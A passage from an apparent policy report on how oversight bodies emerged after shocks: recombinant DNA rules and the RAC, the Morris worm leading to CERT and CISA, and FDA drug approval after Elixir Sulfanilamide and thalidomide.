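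Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to settle in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the city considered a ban, and the company left. It settled in Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had rules.

Scheffler argues from this history that local regulation helped the industry by making public opposition more predictable. The argument is persuasive for Boston but probably doesn't generalise far. Both companies also wanted to be close to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which gave Cambridge unusual bargaining power. In California, Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville instead of Berkeley because it expected Berkeley to regulate them. When Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them.

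Cambridge's independence also weakened once the companies began paying taxes. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that Vellucci told him privately before a hearing, "I'm going to roast you", then added that he wanted the company to come.

### Congress and Britain

A federal law could have covered every company in the country. Congress debated bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none of them. Activists disrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, and a coalition that included well-known scientists warned that commercial interests would undermine the Guidelines. But Cohen worked hard to prevent legislation. So did James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had joined the call for a moratorium in 1974 and then regretted it, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

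The evidence was also changing. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to cause a dangerous gut infection. Biologists then discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria apparently cannot process, so a bacterium could not normally use a natural animal gene. NIH began relaxing the Guidelines in late 1978. The lobbying and the new evidence worked against the bills at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

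Britain also began with experts, but it later connected their advice to workplace safety law. The Medical Research Council, which funded much of the country's molecular biology, set up a working party to respond to Berg's letter. *Envisioning grassroots science* describes an early system in which bodies such as the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group evaluated risks. By 1990, Fredrickson reports, the statutory authority was the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of safety at work, and a specialist committee advised it on genetic modification.

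The British arrangement looks better on at least two of the five tests. Safety law applies to a laboratory because people work there, so a company cannot escape it by doing without grants. The Health and Safety Executive also had no biology programme to promote. Britain could give the job of overseeing recombinant DNA work to an existing inspectorate, so it did not need a new one.

### Too much oversight, or too little?

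Fifty years later, scientists and policymakers still hold up Asilomar as a model of self-governance (Hurlbut, 2025, *Taking responsibility*), and people now cite it in debates about AI. On this view, the researchers who best understood the risk admitted it early, accepted limits on their own work and kept the public's trust.

Watson thought the rules were unnecessary. At Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium he had helped to start, and another participant immediately asked him what had changed in six months. There was some evidence for his view at the time, as two British scientists had presented findings at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. By 1991 none of the imagined disasters had happened. The rules also meant that Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT, in New York or further away while they waited for the university's P3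 laboratory.

Fredrickson replies that a fair judgement of Asilomar must ignore what people learned later. He issued the Guidelines, so he was hardly neutral, but he is mostly right. In 1975, scientists had to run the experiments to learn whether they were dangerous. Graded containment let most of them go ahead under restrictions that NIH could relax as results came in, and it began to do so after about two and a half years. The restrictions seem a modest burden in return for protection against a possible epidemic, although they were harder on a student who needed results than on established scientists.

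The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge review board, made almost the opposite criticism, arguing that the scientists had kept control by treating recombinant DNA as a purely technical problem. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened Asilomar by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should direct the research, but did not invite him. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it.

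A narrow agenda was practical, because the participants had three and a half days and barely agreed on containment. But there is good evidence that many of them also wanted to keep legislators away. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg worried that the recommendations would turn into legislation, and Fredrickson himself says the central theme of the controversy was scientists' belief in their right to regulate themselves. Krimsky's criticism is strongest on commerce. The scientists judged the biological risk reasonably well, but the system they created had no authority over the companies some of them were about to found.

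### What lasted

By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and the RAC was running out of work. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a presidential commission on medical ethics published a report on genetic engineering, and in 1983 a working group recommended that the RAC review early experiments in transferring genes into people. Human gene transfer, one of the subjects Baltimore had excluded from Asilomar, then became the committee's main work.

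The RAC approved its first clinical study in 1988, and in 1990 researchers carried out the first approved gene transfer study on a child with a severe immune disorder. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale, had already announced in 1984 that it would regulate gene therapy, so the two reviews overlapped. In 1996 the director of NIH proposed abolishing the RAC. It survived, but from 1997 it could only advise, and the FDA alone approved trials. On the fourth test, the RAC lost its power over gene therapy less than ten years after approving its first study.

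In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene transfer trial, and investigators found several failures of oversight. His death brought back some scrutiny. The FDA announced closer monitoring of trials, and NIH required researchers to get the RAC's advice before their local committees reviewed a study. NIH and the FDA later opened a public database of trials. But the RAC did not get its veto back, and the stronger response came from the FDA, which already had the power to refuse trials.

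The Institute of Medicine reassessed the RAC's role in 2014. In 2019 NIH streamlined gene therapy oversight and replaced the committee with a forum on emerging biotechnology. The RAC had lasted more than 44 years under its own name, over four times the ten-year threshold, but for at least half of that time it had less power than it began with.

The NIH Guidelines and local biosafety committees that came out of the recombinant DNA alarm are still in place. In 2024, NIH added requirements for gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population. In 2025, it told institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees' meetings, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). NIH began work on replacing the Guidelines in September 2025 and published a draft on 19 August 2026. Comments closed on 19 October, and the existing Guidelines apply until a final version takes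 effect.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the rules from genetic modification to all biohazards, including natural germs that cause human disease. It would also create a national centre to analyse laboratory accidents independently. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that institutions would have to post all incident reports online, whereas today people must request them under freedom of information law. Other changes loosen control. A single committee member could approve some lower-risk experiments, and genetically modified plants would fall outside the policy. (A separate new policy covers federally funded research on dangerous pathogens. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that its vague wording will confuse matters, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).)

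The draft keeps the 1976 enforcement method. It covers all biomedical research with biohazards at any institution that takes NIH money, including projects funded by others, and NIH could end the grants of an institution that broke the rules. The draft only encourages everyone else to comply, and NIH asked the public how to persuade them.

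## What did the first internet security incidents build?

On the evening of 2 November 1988, the Morris worm, a program written by Cornell University graduate student Robert Tappan Morris, began copying itself from computer to computer across the internet. Within about two weeks, the Defense Department's research agency had founded an emergency team to help with such incidents. Hundreds of organisations around the world have since set up similar teams.

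The team could help anyone who asked, but it could not give orders. Congress did not pass a law requiring companies in critical industries to report serious cyberattacks until 2022, and the rule needed to put that law into effect was still awaiting approval in November 2026. In the United States, a company can sell ordinary software without any oversight body first approving it as secure.

### The worm

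The internet of 1988 was mainly a network for researchers. It had grown out of the Arpanet, which DARPA, the agency founded as ARPA after Sputnik, had established in 1969. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, a 1989 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counts more than 500 linked networks and 60,000 computers. There had been about 200 computers in 1982. Each university, laboratory or agency looked after its own machines, and nobody was in charge of the whole network.

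The worm got into computers through two flaws in widely used software and by guessing weak passwords. It kept copying itself, and the copies used up so much computing capacity that machines slowed down or became useless, but it did not delete files or steal data. Morris released the worm on purpose but meant it to spread quietly and misjudged how fast it would multiply, so the shock was mostly an accident. Computer experts thought a slightly different version could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks.

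Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had a partial fix before dawn the next day, and the worm was mostly gone by Friday evening. Getting the fix to other sites was harder, because many had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves and so could not receive the email that carried the advice. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) records that a warning posted from Harvard in the early hours of Thursday took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a few miles away. The Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory had no on-site expert in the affected operating system, received conflicting advice and did not get the first fix until Thursday evening. The worm's traffic looked routine, so the military's network monitoring centre had not spotted it.

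Nobody was responsible for collecting figures on the worm's infections or costs, so the true numbers were unknown. Most accounts say that it infected 6,000 computers, but this is a guess. GAO reports that somebody apparently took an estimate that 10 percent of the machines at MIT were infected and applied it to the whole internet. Other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total at between 1,000 and 3,000. The same researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million, but the lower figure is too low, because Lawrence Livermore laboratory alone put its losses at $100,000 and a NASA centre lost another $72,500.

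### Eleven recommendations and a team of five

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, brought together more than 75 researchers and administrators to work out what had gone wrong. They agreed unanimously on 11 recommendations. The first was to set up a central coordination centre where people who ran computers could report problems and get solutions at any hour. They also wanted a response team, emergency telephone lines, better training and a way to check that a fix was genuine. They credited an "old boy network" of computer scientists, rather than government staff, with beating the worm.

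None of the recommendations placed a duty on the companies that sold the flawed software. In the closest one, the group asked for legal protection for anyone who issued a fix that caused damage. Most of the speakers ran computers or networks and had just spent two days struggling to reach one another, so they asked for the help they had lacked.

DARPA founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) in mid-November. It could move this fast because it needed no new law and could house the team at an existing federally funded research centre, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), a memo to the defence secretary, called for a national centre staffed around the clock and modelled on the institute's prototype. It also warned that the department had avoided a "major catastrophe"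 only because of a few talented people and the nature of this particular worm.

CERT had a core of five people and more than 100 specialists on call. It collected reports of incidents and flaws, warned people who might be affected, and helped coordinate fixes. It could not inspect a computer, make a company repair its software or fine anybody. According to GAO, CERT had "no authority", and CERT's officials knew that people would act on its recommendations only if they came to trust it.

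On the five tests, CERT had a mandate to deal with risks and some technical staff. Its budget was less secure, since it expected to rely on DARPA for three to five years until somebody else agreed to pay. It had no right of access and no power to stop anything. It was also not fully independent, because DARPA had created the Arpanet and the Software Engineering Institute existed to get new software into defence systems faster. This conflict of interest mattered less because CERT could not compel anyone to act.

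### What the auditors found

GAO published its findings in June 1989. Congressman Edward Markey, who asked for the study, had first written to GAO on 14 October 1988, nearly three weeks before the worm, and he and the auditors later agreed what the study should cover. Congress might therefore have taken some interest in the subject even without the worm, but there is no sign that anybody was about to found a response team.

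The auditors found three weaknesses: nobody was responsible for security across the internet, many sites were careless about security, and fixes for known flaws arrived late or not at all. The lack of central responsibility was the easiest to improve, and CERT was already working on it, but CERT could do much less about the late or missing fixes.

More than a month after the worm, several software vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the flaws it had used. Some preferred to wait for the next version of their software, which could take six to nine months. Officials at one large vendor said that a single flaw might need about 12 different fixes for different machines, that a hasty fix could introduce a new flaw, and that sending a fix to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. These difficulties were real, but the vendor was deciding whether to spend its own money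 to prevent losses that would mostly fall on other people.

In October 1988, Berkeley sent out a fix for a flaw in a file-transfer program. Publishing the fix also revealed the flaw to intruders, who used it to break into Lawrence Livermore and the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation, late that year. Livermore's staff had fixed the machines that ran Berkeley's software, but the vendor of their other machines had not released a fix, and staff could not write their own because the vendor kept the source code secret. Mitre's staff had installed the fix on many computers, but not on the one the intruders found. A rule for vendors might have helped Livermore but not Mitre.

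GAO recommended that the president's science adviser coordinate the creation of a group to set security policy for the whole internet. Its members would come from the agencies that funded the research networks, and it would become part of the management of a planned, faster national network. The group would therefore have had close to a dual mandate, much like the National Institutes of Health with recombinant DNA. GAO wanted the group to involve software vendors and consider a policy on software fixes, but did not suggest giving it power over the vendors.

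The government punished only Morris. The auditors had doubted whether existing laws covered worms, since Congress had not written any of them with worms in mind. In 1990 a jury convicted Morris anyway under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and a judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

### From one team to hundreds

DARPA had intended CERT to be a prototype for other teams, and it quickly became one. The Department of Energy began setting up its own centre in February 1989. That October another worm spread through a network that NASA and the Department of Energy used, and the new teams had trouble coordinating. In 1990 they formed an international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which now has more than 700 teams. Few of the oversight bodies that followed other shocks have spread so widely. A university, a bank or a government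 could start a response team without new legal powers, and would itself benefit from having one.

CERT also found a way to pressure vendors. In 2000 it adopted a policy of publishing most flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor had produced a fix. This pressure resembles the influence of the National Transportation Safety Board but is weaker, because no law requires a software company to respond to CERT.

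In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security set up a national response team, US-CERT, in partnership with the team at Carnegie Mellon. In November 2018 Congress turned the part of the department that handled this work into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Like many of the reorganisations that Peters and Hogwood counted, the 2018 law mostly gave existing staff a new name and a higher status, but it also made CISA a statutory body, which a president cannot abolish by executive order.

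CISA has real authority only over civilian federal agencies, which it can order to repair a flaw by a deadline or to disconnect a product altogether. It still serves private companies mainly as CERT did in 1988, by warning them and helping those that want help.

### The duty to report

For more than three decades, the government relied on victims of cyberattacks to report them. In December 2020 a security company, FireEye, revealed that intruders had broken into its network. Its investigation led to the discovery that Russian spies had hidden code in an update to network management software made by another company, SolarWinds. Thousands of organisations, including several federal departments, had installed the update. The government learned of the spying because FireEye had investigated its own break-in and told others. CISA then ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software. In May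 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down a pipeline that carried almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast.

These attacks, and fear of more after Russia invaded Ukraine, led Congress to pass the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Under the act, organisations in critical industries will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If CISA thinks an organisation has failed to report, it can demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce the subpoena in court. This would partly pass the third test, since CISA could get information from an unwilling company. But like the National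 Transportation Safety Board, CISA could use most of this power only after something has gone wrong.

None of this applies until CISA issues a final rule. It proposed one in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. In July 2026 it expected to finish by September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. CISA released a more detailed reporting form on 9 November, but for now only federal civilian agencies have to report to it, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

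DARPA founded CERT in about two weeks, while CISA has spent more than four and a half years on its incident-reporting rule. A department shutdown caused some of the delay, but a reporting requirement also takes longer to create than a voluntary service. CERT could offer help without defining who had to accept it, whereas CISA has to define which organisations must report and what counts as an incident, and each affected industry has a reason to object. Many of the comments to CISA asked for a narrower rule, a lighter burden and closer agreement with the reports that other federal agencies already require.

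### A board without members

The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to give computing something like the National Transportation Safety Board. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022, following an executive order by President Biden, to investigate major incidents and recommend improvements. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency managed and paid for it. Its members came from government agencies and private companies. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on the companies it investigated to cooperate.

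The Cyber Safety Review Board was still willing to criticise a powerful company. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft-hosted email accounts of senior American officials. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, recounts that the board called the intrusion preventable and faulted Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft's president told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. This is good evidence that an investigator without formal powers can influence a software maker, at least one that sells a lot to the government.

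The board then began but never finished an investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telecommunications companies. In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the dismissal memo, which gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". That May, Senator Warner's office (2025) published a letter in which senators asked the department to re-establish the board.

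The administration left Biden's executive order in force, so the board still existed legally but had no members left to do its work. Members of the National Transportation Safety Board would have been harder to remove because they serve fixed terms under a statute. The review board had operated for less than three years, so it fails the test of lasting, whatever happens to the order.

### The catalogue of flaws

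Response teams need to know whether they are talking about the same flaw. Since 1999 a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, has given each known flaw its own number. Companies, governments and security products worldwide use these numbers. The Mitre Corporation runs the catalogue with American government funding, which in recent years has come through CISA.

On 15 April 2025 Mitre warned the catalogue's board that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Some board members announced a foundation to find other sources of money, and in May the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database, which it had been preparing for some time. By then the catalogue had operated for a quarter of a century, more than twice the ten-year threshold, but it still depended on one government to renew Mitre's contract.

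### CISA in 2026

Being established by law has not protected CISA from staffing cuts. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the workforce, had left or been fired since Trump returned to office. CISA had no confirmed director in that time. State and local officials and industry leaders told a senator that the agency had become slower to respond.

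The administration has also been trying to rebuild part of what it cut. In September 2026 CISA was preparing to hire about 250 people (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*), which would replace about a quarter of the staff it had lost. The prospective hires still needed clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Nobody outside the agency seems to know which skills it has lost. Democrats in Congress asked government auditors to find out, and a proposed bill would require CISA to assess this itself (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*).

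The White House's budget for fiscal 2027 proposed eliminating nearly 900 more posts at CISA. CyberScoop found a proposed funding cut of $707 million in one budget document and $361 million in another, possibly because they started from different baselines. A House spending bill in June was less severe. It offered CISA $2.4 billion, which Democrats called a cut of $250 million, and set aside $31 million for hiring, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*.

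One of the proposed cuts is to CISA's chemical security programme, the closest thing the agency has had to an ordinary inspectorate. The programme was set up to inspect plants that terrorists might attack or rob, and it has little to do with software. Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the budget would close the programme and cut more than 200 posts tied to inspections and oversight. About $300 million and hundreds of staff would move into CISA from another office, but for that office's existing work on weapons of mass destruction. CISA's total budget is therefore a poor measure of how much it can do about software.

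### A success, or a substitute for rules?

CERT was arguably one of the most useful bodies in this history for the effort it took to set up. It was created in about two weeks, started with five people, and still does much the same work at Carnegie Mellon 38 years later. During the Morris worm, people who had a fix could not reliably reach the people who needed it, which did more than anything else to prolong the incident. CERT addressed that failure.

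Its lack of power may even have helped, because companies are more likely to disclose an embarrassing flaw to a team that cannot fine them. A regulator founded in 1988 would also have had to write rules for a fast-growing network whose future uses nobody could foresee. GAO noted that no technical measure then available could remove all of the internet's weaknesses without losing the openness that researchers valued. Strict rules written for a few hundred research networks might have become outdated, or might have discouraged the small companies that later built much of the internet.

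The case against CERT is that it made insecure software easier to tolerate. Customers got free help cleaning up, and vendors could keep selling flawed software at little cost to themselves. Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who wrote one of the first analyses of the worm, argues in CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023) that the field never fully learned the lessons of 1988. Programmers still use languages that allow the same kinds of errors, organisations still hide break-ins, and a security industry worth billions of dollars still fails to protect many systems.

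Spafford argues persuasively that the problem persists, but this does not show that CERT took the place of rules on software makers. It could have done so only if somebody had been close to imposing such rules in 1988. Neither the 75 people at the post-mortem nor the auditors, who had described the vendors' delays in detail, asked for them. Without CERT, there would probably still have been no rules and a slower response to the next worm.

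The criticism is stronger for the years after SolarWinds. By then the internet was no longer an experiment, and the intruders had reached their victims through a vendor's own update. Congress responded by requiring attacks to be reported, mainly by the organisations that suffer them rather than by the companies whose software lets the attackers in. This followed the pattern set in 1988 of improving the response to attacks without regulating the software. It was probably easier to do because the later attackers were spies and criminals, whom people could blame instead of whoever should have checked the software.

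Governments can regulate software makers. In 2024 the European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for most products that contain software, makes manufacturers report flaws that attackers are using, and lets national authorities order unsafe products off the market. Most of its duties are due to start in December 2027, 39 years after the Morris worm.

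## Which accidents led to bodies that can refuse or stop a technology?

Unlike ordinary software, a new medicine cannot go on sale in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and a nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Congress gave the FDA its power to refuse new drugs after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and expanded that power after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad. But the government could already refuse licences for nuclear power decades before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. That accident showed how poorly the regulator had used its powers, and the nuclear industry responded by founding its own inspectorate.

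### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the FDA looked for adulterated or mislabelled products that were already on sale, and the government then had to prove its case in court. The lawyer David Cavers describes how hard this was in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The government spent ten years and $75,000 getting false tuberculosis claims off the label of a medicine that had started out as a horse liniment. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract that diabetics took instead of insulin, was acquitted under a rule that required the government to prove fraud as well as falsehood. No rule covered dangerous drugs that were honestly labelled.

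In the spring of 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, had a small group that included Cavers draft a replacement. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill that June without having read all of it, and it spent five years in Congress. Makers of patent medicines opposed it, as did apple growers, who disliked its limits on lead and arsenic residues, and many newspapers and magazines, which feared losing advertising. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

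In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and effective drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, named it Elixir Sulfanilamide, and sent out 633 shipments in September. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that a few animal tests, or a look at the medical journals, would have revealed the danger. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, died of kidney failure after one to three weeks of illness. Later counts put the deaths at 105 or 107.

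The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the remaining bottles, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The agency could legally seize the medicine only because an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no law. Massengill paid $26,100 in fines, according to *Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015).

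### How the deaths changed the bill

Tugwell's bill would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the elixir, but only after people had started taking it, so it would not necessarily have prevented the poisonings. The drafters had worked within the old system of catching offenders afterward, and Cavers thought a general licensing system could never have passed. But in the autumn of 1937, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had reviewed their safety. A fuller version from the House became part of the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938. Cavers calls the deaths "directly responsible" for this addition.

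In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin examine this history. They start from many scholars' view that regulation emerges when a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry forces politicians to act. This view is the main alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries get the regulation that suits them.

The deaths clearly changed what the 1938 act contained, but there is less evidence that public anger got it passed. Newspapers covered the poisonings, yet Cavers says most people knew nothing about the bill. Five months after it became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Opposition also continued after the deaths. In March 1938, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which the FDA's supporters considered their worst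 defeat. In June, apple growers won a provision in the House that would have made the FDA's regulations much easier to block in court, although negotiators from the two chambers later softened it.

Officials probably mattered more than public anger. Politicians could have blamed the poisonings on one careless company, but the secretary of agriculture sent Congress a report that presented them as an avoidable result of weak law. Gaw credits the report, which included a mother's letter to Roosevelt and a photograph of her dead six-year-old daughter, with getting the stalled bill redrafted. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a critical review of a later book by Carpenter, also emphasises how FDA officials used their opportunities to gain influence.

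As Kingdon's theory would predict, a bill already existed in 1937 and agency officials already knew the agency's weaknesses, but the most important clause was added after the deaths. A shock can therefore help a stalled bill pass and also lead legislators to add a new power to it, at least when that power is simple enough to draft in a few weeks.

### How approval before sale works

The 1938 act required the maker of a new drug to submit its safety studies, a list of ingredients, a description of how it made the drug, samples and the proposed label. The government could refuse the application if the tests showed that the drug was unsafe, if the tests were inadequate, or if there was too little information to tell whether the drug was safe.

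The 1938 rule put the burden of proof on the maker. Before then, a company could sell a medicine even if nobody knew whether it was poisonous. Under the rule, the FDA could refuse a drug for lack of evidence that it was safe. This also solved much of the problem of getting access to companies' studies, because a company that withheld them could not sell its drug. The FDA did not have to discover that a dangerous product existed, find the laboratory and demand its records.

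The 1938 rule was still weak because a company could start selling a drug if the government did nothing for 60 days. Officials could extend the wait to 180 days, but an overworked or timid agency would approve drugs by default. Companies could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing, and Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes these tests as practically unsupervised.

*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* credits the law with turning the FDA from a policing agency into one that evaluated new drugs. The FDA now met four of the five tests, with a mandate to find risks, technical staff, access to the maker's evidence and the power to refuse. It only partly met the fifth, independence, because it belonged to the Department of Agriculture. In 1933 the department had tightened the limit on lead arsenate left on fruit, then loosened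 it after growers protested. The department had no such conflict over medicines, which it had no reason to promote, and the FDA left the department in 1940.

### Thalidomide

Frances Kelsey had helped with the animal studies of the elixir as a graduate student in Chicago. By 1960 she was a medical officer at the FDA, and one of her first assignments was an application to sell thalidomide, which was already popular in Europe. Kelsey thought the company's safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, which repeatedly restarted the 60-day review period. While she waited, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy.

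American patients took the drug anyway. The company had distributed over 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors under the exemption for testing, and the doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 624 of whom were pregnant. Seidman reports that ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these American tablets in the critical months of pregnancy. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

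Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. His reform bill had nearly failed when the American public learned about thalidomide in 1962. The news revived the bill and changed its purpose, as the elixir had done with an earlier bill. Congress then passed a law named after Kefauver that did much more about testing than about prices.

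The table shows how the rules changed.

| | 1906 act | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed before sale | None | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| If the agency did nothing | Sale continued | Sale could begin after 60 days | Sale could not begin |
| Testing on people | No federal control | Exempt from approval | Testing plan filed with the FDA; consent rules |

Companies now had to prove effectiveness with "adequate and well-controlled investigations", so testimonials from doctors were no longer enough.

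Critics argue that the new law did not address what went wrong with thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024) notes that the FDA had not rejected the drug but was still reviewing it, and might eventually have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who believe that the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. They may be right, and requiring proof of effectiveness would certainly not have helped, because thalidomide worked as a sedative. But the American victims had received the drug through the loophole for testing, which the 1962 law narrowed. The law also ended the automatic approval of drugs when a reviewer such as Kelsey did not object in time.

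### Did the 1962 rules keep out good drugs?

New drugs became much more expensive to develop. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for one product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Companies also introduced fewer new chemical entities (drugs built on compounds nobody had sold before) in the United States, falling from 233 between 1957 and 1961 to 76 between 1967 and 1971.

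The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments caused the whole decline. He modelled how the supply of new drugs had responded to demand from 1948 to 1962, forecast the following years from that model, and attributed the entire shortfall to the new rules. He also looked for the waste the rules should have prevented, reasoning that if advertising had been tricking doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand for those drugs should have fallen as doctors learned that they didn't work. He found little sign of such a fall, even before 1962.

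Peltzman estimated that patients saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. But they lost $300–400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year. His figures for safety were much more speculative, since nobody knew how many disasters the rules had prevented. Still, he thought Americans would probably be better off accepting more risk for faster progress.

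The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed in 22 years. It also refused to put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that British patients could get and Americans could not. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined. The challenge was partly unfair because it left out drugs that companies never developed, which nobody could name.

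William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in the two countries and concluded that American caution had done more harm than good. FDA staff told Seidman that the agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972 because one suspicious official could block them. In 1974 the director of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials of a lag, and Wardell testified that the FDA had improved markedly.

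Peltzman's method was flawed, however, because he blamed regulation for everything his model did not explain. Companies might have used up the easier discoveries, thalidomide might have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious without any new law, and better science would have made safety testing more expensive anyway. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, compared the United States with Britain to separate these causes. British companies faced most of the same conditions, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

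Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the American rules, those rules roughly doubled the cost of discovering a drug. A fuller statistical analysis found that they multiplied the cost by between 1.8 and 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. The comparison is imperfect because Grabowski and colleagues had only two years of British data from before 1962. But Britain also tightened its rules somewhat in 1963, so their method probably understates the effect of the American rules.

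Peltzman was therefore right that the rules discouraged new drugs, but he exaggerated how much. Whether the rules were worth it depends partly on how many disasters they prevented, which is impossible to count. An agency like the FDA is also likely to be too cautious, because journalists can photograph the victims of a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely know it. FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt said he could not find one congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug.

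The balance looks different in an emergency. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. This is strong evidence that delay can do great harm, but not that approval is unnecessary, since the vaccines still went through large trials.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States required something close to approval before sale for nuclear power from the start of the private industry, without any accident to prompt it. Nuclear power began as a government monopoly under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, but they needed a permit to build one and a licence to operate it, and the applicant had to show that the plant would be safe.

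The AEC lacked independence because the 1954 law required it both to encourage the nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. In the early 1970s, tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. At AEC hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the agency's researchers testified that they shared these doubts and that their superiors had discounted them.

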